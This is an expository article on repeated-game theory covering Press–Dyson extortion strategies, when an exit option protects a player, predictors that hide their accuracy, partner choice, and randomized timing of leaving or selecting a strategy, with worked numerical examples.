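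*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how precisely an opponent can do this. Its numerical examples use the conventional payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. In one example, the opponent looks only at the last round and cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only it cooperated, 7/26 if only the agent cooperated, and 0 if neither did.

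In the long run, the opponent's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the agent's does, however the agent plays. If the agent always cooperates, the opponent cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the agent averages 1.91 and the opponent 3.73. The agent can't do better by defecting, because anything that lowers the opponent's average also lowers the agent's. A longer memory doesn't help the agent either.

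Press and Dyson call this extortion. It belongs to a larger family, the zero-determinant strategies, which let one player impose a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. The name comes from Press and Dyson's proof, which sets a determinant to zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a simpler proof that also shows what the opponent depends on.

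For each round, take the opponent's payoff above 1 and subtract three times the agent's payoff above 1. Call the result the imbalance.

| Opponent's move | Agent's move | Imbalance | Opponent's next chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −4 | 22/26 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −13 | 13/26 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the opponent's expected move changes from one round to the next by the imbalance divided by 26. For example, after mutual cooperation it falls from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. Adding up these changes over many rounds cancels everything except the first and last moves. The expected total imbalance therefore stays between −26 and 26 however long the game lasts, so the average imbalance per round shrinks towards zero.

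### What happens if the agent can quit

The cancellation works only if the game continues. If the extortioner opens by cooperating and the agent defects and then leaves, the agent earns 5 and the extortioner earns 0. The imbalance stays at −13 because there are no later rounds to correct it.

*Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers linear relations between the two players' total payoffs and the expected number of rounds. If the other player can quit after any round, a player can enforce such a relation only if it balances on average in every round the game can reach, whatever move the other player makes in that round.

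For any point the game can reach, the proof compares leaving just before the next round with playing exactly one more round and then leaving. The relation has to hold in both cases, and they differ only by that one round, so the round's expected imbalance must be zero. Conversely, if the expected imbalance is zero in every round, the total imbalance is zero on average whenever the agent leaves.

The extortioner in the example fails this test. If it cooperates with probability p in some round, the expected imbalance is 7 − 11p when the agent cooperates and −13p when the agent defects, and no value of p makes both zero.

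In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kangas shows that the enforcing player has to cooperate with the same probability p in every round, whatever has happened before. The only relation it can then enforce is

(1 + p) × its total + (4 − p) × the other's total = 5(1 + 3p − p²) × the expected number of rounds.

If p is one half, for example, 1.5 times its own total plus 3.5 times the other player's total equals 11.25 times the expected number of rounds. The right-hand side is never zero, so no relation holds between the payoffs alone. Extortion fails even with the number of rounds included, because it requires the coefficients of the two totals to have opposite signs, and here both are positive.

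The theorem assumes that leaving pays nothing within the game, that at least one round takes place, and that the game has a finite expected length. The agent may leave for an outside option, but a severance payment counted in the totals would change the equations. The result also depends on the game, since Kangas gives another game with two actions per player in which a relation between payoffs alone can still hold.

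The theorem protects the agent less than it may seem to. It shows that an extortioner can't guarantee its terms against every possible pattern of quitting, including quitting for no reason, but an extortioner that knows why the agent would quit doesn't need that guarantee.

### Keeping the agent just above its threshold

If the agent stays whenever it expects to average at least the value of its outside option, the extortioner can choose its extortion factor, which was 3 in the example, so that the agent gets almost exactly that value by fully cooperating. The table uses Press and Dyson's formulas.

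| Agent's outside option per round | Extortion factor that just matches it | Extortioner earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 3.33 |

The agent gets better terms only if it has a better alternative or makes the opponent believe it has one. Suppose the opponent would get 1 a round without the agent and thinks the agent's outside option is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. If the opponent offers 1.5, the agent leaves half the time, so the opponent averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. If it offers 2.5, it keeps the agent and earns 3.33. It should therefore offer 2.5, even though an agent with the worse alternative would have accepted 1.5. An opponent that can predict exactly when the agent would leave doesn't need to offer more than the agent would accept.

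People do give in to extortion by machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people who had learned the game cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion earned more than generosity when play was long and people knew they were playing a computer.

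An agent that quickly switches to whichever strategy scores best is especially vulnerable to extortion. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations that played against each other and adapted at different speeds. The slower population learned to extort the faster one, and in one setting it took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Extortion works badly between equally stubborn players, though. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) point out that two extortioners hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

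### Rationing an advantage

An opponent that can predict the agent's moves may hide this ability by not always using it. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a player who always knows what the other player will do but sometimes guesses wrong on purpose. The other player estimates how often the guesses are right and leaves for good once this estimate exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the agent hides a coin in one of four places each round, and the opponent, who can see where the coin is, earns 1 for each correct guess. The agent begins as if it had already seen one correct guess in four, and leaves when its estimate of the opponent's success rate rises above one third. If the first guess is right, the estimate becomes 2/5 and the agent leaves. If the opponent misses the first guess, the estimate falls to 1/5. A correct guess then raises it to 2/6, which is not above one third,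 so the agent stays. Another correct guess raises it to 3/7, and the agent leaves.

By Wang's formula, the opponent's best plan depends on how much it values a point next round compared with a point now:

- **Less than 0.62 of a point:** it guesses correctly at once and loses the agent.
- **Between 0.62 and 0.75:** it misses once, then guesses correctly twice before the agent leaves.
- **More than 0.75:** it misses once and guesses correctly once, then repeats two misses and a correct guess forever.

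The patient opponent predicts correctly a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance, and the agent never leaves. This does the agent little harm if one third is the break-even rate, where leaving is as good as staying. But if the agent raises its threshold above the break-even rate just to avoid false alarms, the opponent can keep its accuracy between the two and profit without making the agent leave. The agent should therefore derive the threshold from its outside option, and allow for uncertainty separately.

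Wang acknowledges that the model's agent is mechanical. It only counts correct guesses, so it overlooks the suspiciously regular pattern of two misses and a hit. A less predictable pattern would be harder to notice, and the opponent would give up very little to produce one.

### Leaving when it costs more than staying

An agent can also leave too readily. In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) had 291 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they saw only whether a joint project had succeeded. The project succeeded 98% of the time if both partners cooperated, 50% if one defected, and 10% if both defected. Each partner earned an average of $1.47 when both cooperated and $1.15 when both defected. In most versions, either partner could end the partnership, and both then got a fixed amount in every remaining round.

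The option to leave encouraged cooperation. When both partners would get the same amount after a break-up, students cooperated in 62.6% of first rounds, compared with 48.5% when they couldn't leave. But when leaving paid $1.05, students should never have left, because defecting would have guaranteed them an average of at least $1.15. Yet partnerships had already ended in about a quarter of rounds two to five. In the later games of that version, students earned significantly less on average than those who couldn't leave.

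Two defectors usually get $1.00 each and occasionally $2.50. Wilson and Wu suggest that students who disliked risk preferred the certain $1.05 they got for leaving. Across the versions where leaving paid more than a dollar, students left most often after they had cooperated and the project had failed. Their partner may well have defected, but in the $1.05 version they could have responded by defecting too.

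An opponent can provoke exits like these if it gains when the agent leaves, so before playing, the agent should check what each side would get if either left. In one version, the student who ended the partnership got $1.25 a round and the other got $0.75. Most students left at the first opportunity, although the two then averaged only $1.00 a round. In another version, the student who ended the partnership got less than the other. Students then left less often, but those who began defecting were less likely to go back to cooperating. Under the second arrangement, an opponent that wants the larger share has reason to defect until the agent leaves.

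The best results came from a rule that gave the larger payment to whichever partner had cooperated more. Leaving was inefficient under this rule too, but students cooperated at very high rates and rarely left.

### Opponents that move from partner to partner

The agent's threat to leave does little to deter an opponent that was going to leave anyway. In a large anonymous market, an opponent can defect once, move on before its partner can respond, and do the same to somebody else.

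In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker study a defence in which all players follow an agreed sequence of moves and leave any partner who departs from it. The sequence starts with unprofitable rounds to deter players from defecting and moving on to a new partner. In their example, full cooperation gives each player 8 a round, but if everyone cooperated fully from the start, a player could get 17 every round by defecting on one new partner after another.

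The agreed sequence instead begins with a round of mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, and a round of partial cooperation, which gives 2, before moving to full cooperation, which gives 8 per round. A player who defects in the second round gets 11 and has to start again, for an average of (1 + 11)/2 = 6. Defecting in the third round gives an average of (1 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6.7. Both are below 8, so a patient player does better to stay. Each player loses 13 points in the opening rounds compared with full cooperation, but only once if the pair stays together.

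In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, one opening round of mutual defection is enough to deter players from changing partners. A player who keeps changing partners then averages (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 a round instead of 4, while a player who stays soon averages close to 3. Fleischmann and colleagues show that, in general, finding the opening that deters these players while sacrificing the least payoff is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every game.

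The option to leave lets defectors escape punishment, but it also lets cooperators escape defectors. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, compared these effects in simulations of an evolving population. Averaged over a wide range of settings, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave. That figure depends on the range of settings, but cooperation was at least as high with the option in every setting they tried. One reason is that cooperators stay with each other, so they increasingly play with other cooperators.

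This sorting also affects the agent's outside option, because the players looking for a new partner aren't typical of the population. Suppose a tenth of all players defect and leave after every round, while cooperators stay together except for the 5% of their pairs that chance separates each round. About 53% of the players looking for a partner are defectors, because defectors are always looking. An agent that leaves a cooperative partner will meet an average of 1.1 defectors before it finds another cooperator. If it cooperates with each of them, it loses about 3.3 points in total. An agent that estimated its outside option from the whole population would expect to lose a tenth as much.

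### When a weaker player should stay

Being weaker than the opponent is not in itself a reason to leave, even if the agent loses on average in a single game whatever it does. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) gives the example of a chess player who loses more often than she wins with either of her two styles. When she attacks, she wins 45% of games and loses 55%. When she defends, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest.

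In a match of two games, she attacks in the first game. If she wins, she defends in the second, and otherwise she attacks again. She wins the match with probability 0.45 × (0.10 + 0.75) = 0.3825 and loses it with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. If a match win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, her expected result is +0.08.

She still expects to lose about 0.18 more games than she wins. Switching styles helps only because the match result doesn't depend on the margin. When she is ahead, she can protect a narrow lead, and when she is behind, she can take risks without making the result worse. An agent scored on each game separately gains nothing from switching and should leave if it can do so without penalty.

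A longer match can help if both styles are only slightly losing. Anselmi and Gaujal give an example with an expected result of about +0.45 over 32 games. But if both styles lose on average, the expected result approaches −1 as the match gets longer. They also assume that the opponent never changes style. A predictor that knew the player would defend after a win could prepare for it, so an agent facing such a predictor can't rely on these figures.

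An agent also gives up gains when it leaves an unfair but profitable arrangement. If an extortioner lets it average 1.91 a round and its outside option is worth 1.5, it loses 0.41 a round by leaving. The agent may be able to bargain instead. Press and Dyson compare extortion to an ultimatum game, in which the agent can refuse in the hope of a better offer.

Suppose 100 rounds remain, and the agent defects for ten of them to demand equal terms. Both players' scores soon drop to about 1 point a round, so the agent loses about 9 points by protesting. If the extortioner then agrees to full cooperation, the agent gains 1.09 points in each of the remaining 90 rounds, or about 98 in total. The protest is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the extortioner gives in is above roughly 9%. That chance is zero if the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody is watching, or, as Press and Dyson put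 it, a player who has "gone to lunch". In that case, the agent should accept 1.91 points a round or leave for something better.

### Make the moment of leaving hard to predict

If the opponent knows when the agent will leave, it can cooperate until the last round and then defect, since the agent is leaving anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a cooperating agent that always leaves after 20 rounds would get 0 instead of 3 in the twentieth. If the opponent is certain to defect in that round, the agent should leave after the nineteenth. But an opponent that foresees this will defect in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning can continue back to the first round.

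The agent can avoid this by leaving at random. Suppose it quits with probability 5% after each round, and immediately after any defection. The game lasts 20 rounds on average if both cooperate, and continued cooperation always gives the opponent an expected 60 points. Defecting gives the opponent 4 points now and whatever it can earn elsewhere over the 19 rounds it loses on average. The opponent therefore does better to cooperate unless it can earn more than about 2.95 points a round elsewhere. As with a coin toss, the agent has to keep its random draws private.

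*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) shows that private timing is also essential when an agent practises before deciding whether to play. A player tries one or more strategies in practice games while the opponent learns from them, then selects one strategy for the next game or abstains. The player wants a strategy whose chance of winning that game meets a target, such as 60%, and accepts a small probability, such as 5%, of selecting one that has already fallen below the target.

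A player can't rely on a long winning record, because the opponent may fix its weakness right after the last practice game. If the player stops practicing as soon as the results reach some standard, an opponent that sees the same results can predict when practice will end. It can keep losing until then and fix the weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that with any rule of this kind, the player either makes too many wrong selections or almost always abstains. Randomizing only the final choice between playing and abstaining doesn't help, because the opponent can still predict when practice will end.

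The player must also spread its decision over many possible moments. It can select a strategy at any particular moment with a probability of at most 5%, since the opponent might have chosen that moment in advance. So it needs at least 19 possible stopping points to select a good strategy at least 95% of the time.

Lyu and Xu's method keeps a running score of the evidence that a strategy beats the target. The score rises only when this evidence reaches a new high, and by at most 0.05 per game if the tolerance is 5%. Before practice begins, the player secretly draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player selects the strategy when the score reaches this number, or abstains if practice ends first. With several strategies, the player gives each a shorter test and applies the full method only to the first one that passes.

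The guarantee requires many practice games. Suppose a single strategy starts with a 65% chance of winning, the target is 60% and the tolerance is 5%. No method can guarantee success in fewer than 120 practice games, and the proof for this method allows for 102,400. The opponent must also learn very slowly, or the strategy's advantage will disappear before the player can confirm it. In one simulation, a strategy's chance of winning fell from 80% to 62% and stayed there for more than 50,000 games. The method chose correctly in 94.5% of runs and used 15,041 games on average.

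Practice games are free in Lyu and Xu's problem. At a fee of 0.05 a game, an agent would pay about 752 units for 15,041 practice games to choose a strategy for one game. The guarantee also assumes that, while the player keeps using the same strategy, the opponent doesn't reopen a weakness it has fixed. A predictor might do that to make the strategy look good again.

Lyu and Xu also tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, starting from recorded matches between 21 people and a program that learned their habits. The method had to find a strategy that would win the next round at least 55% of the time. With 80 practice rounds, it succeeded in 8.81% of replays, compared with 4.76% for a standard test that ignores the opponent's learning. Since the method is guaranteed to make a wrong selection in at most 5% of replays, it abstained in at least 86% of them. With 200 practice rounds, it succeeded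 in only 1.55%. Its first test of a strategy then lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the program more time to learn the strategy before the player could use it.
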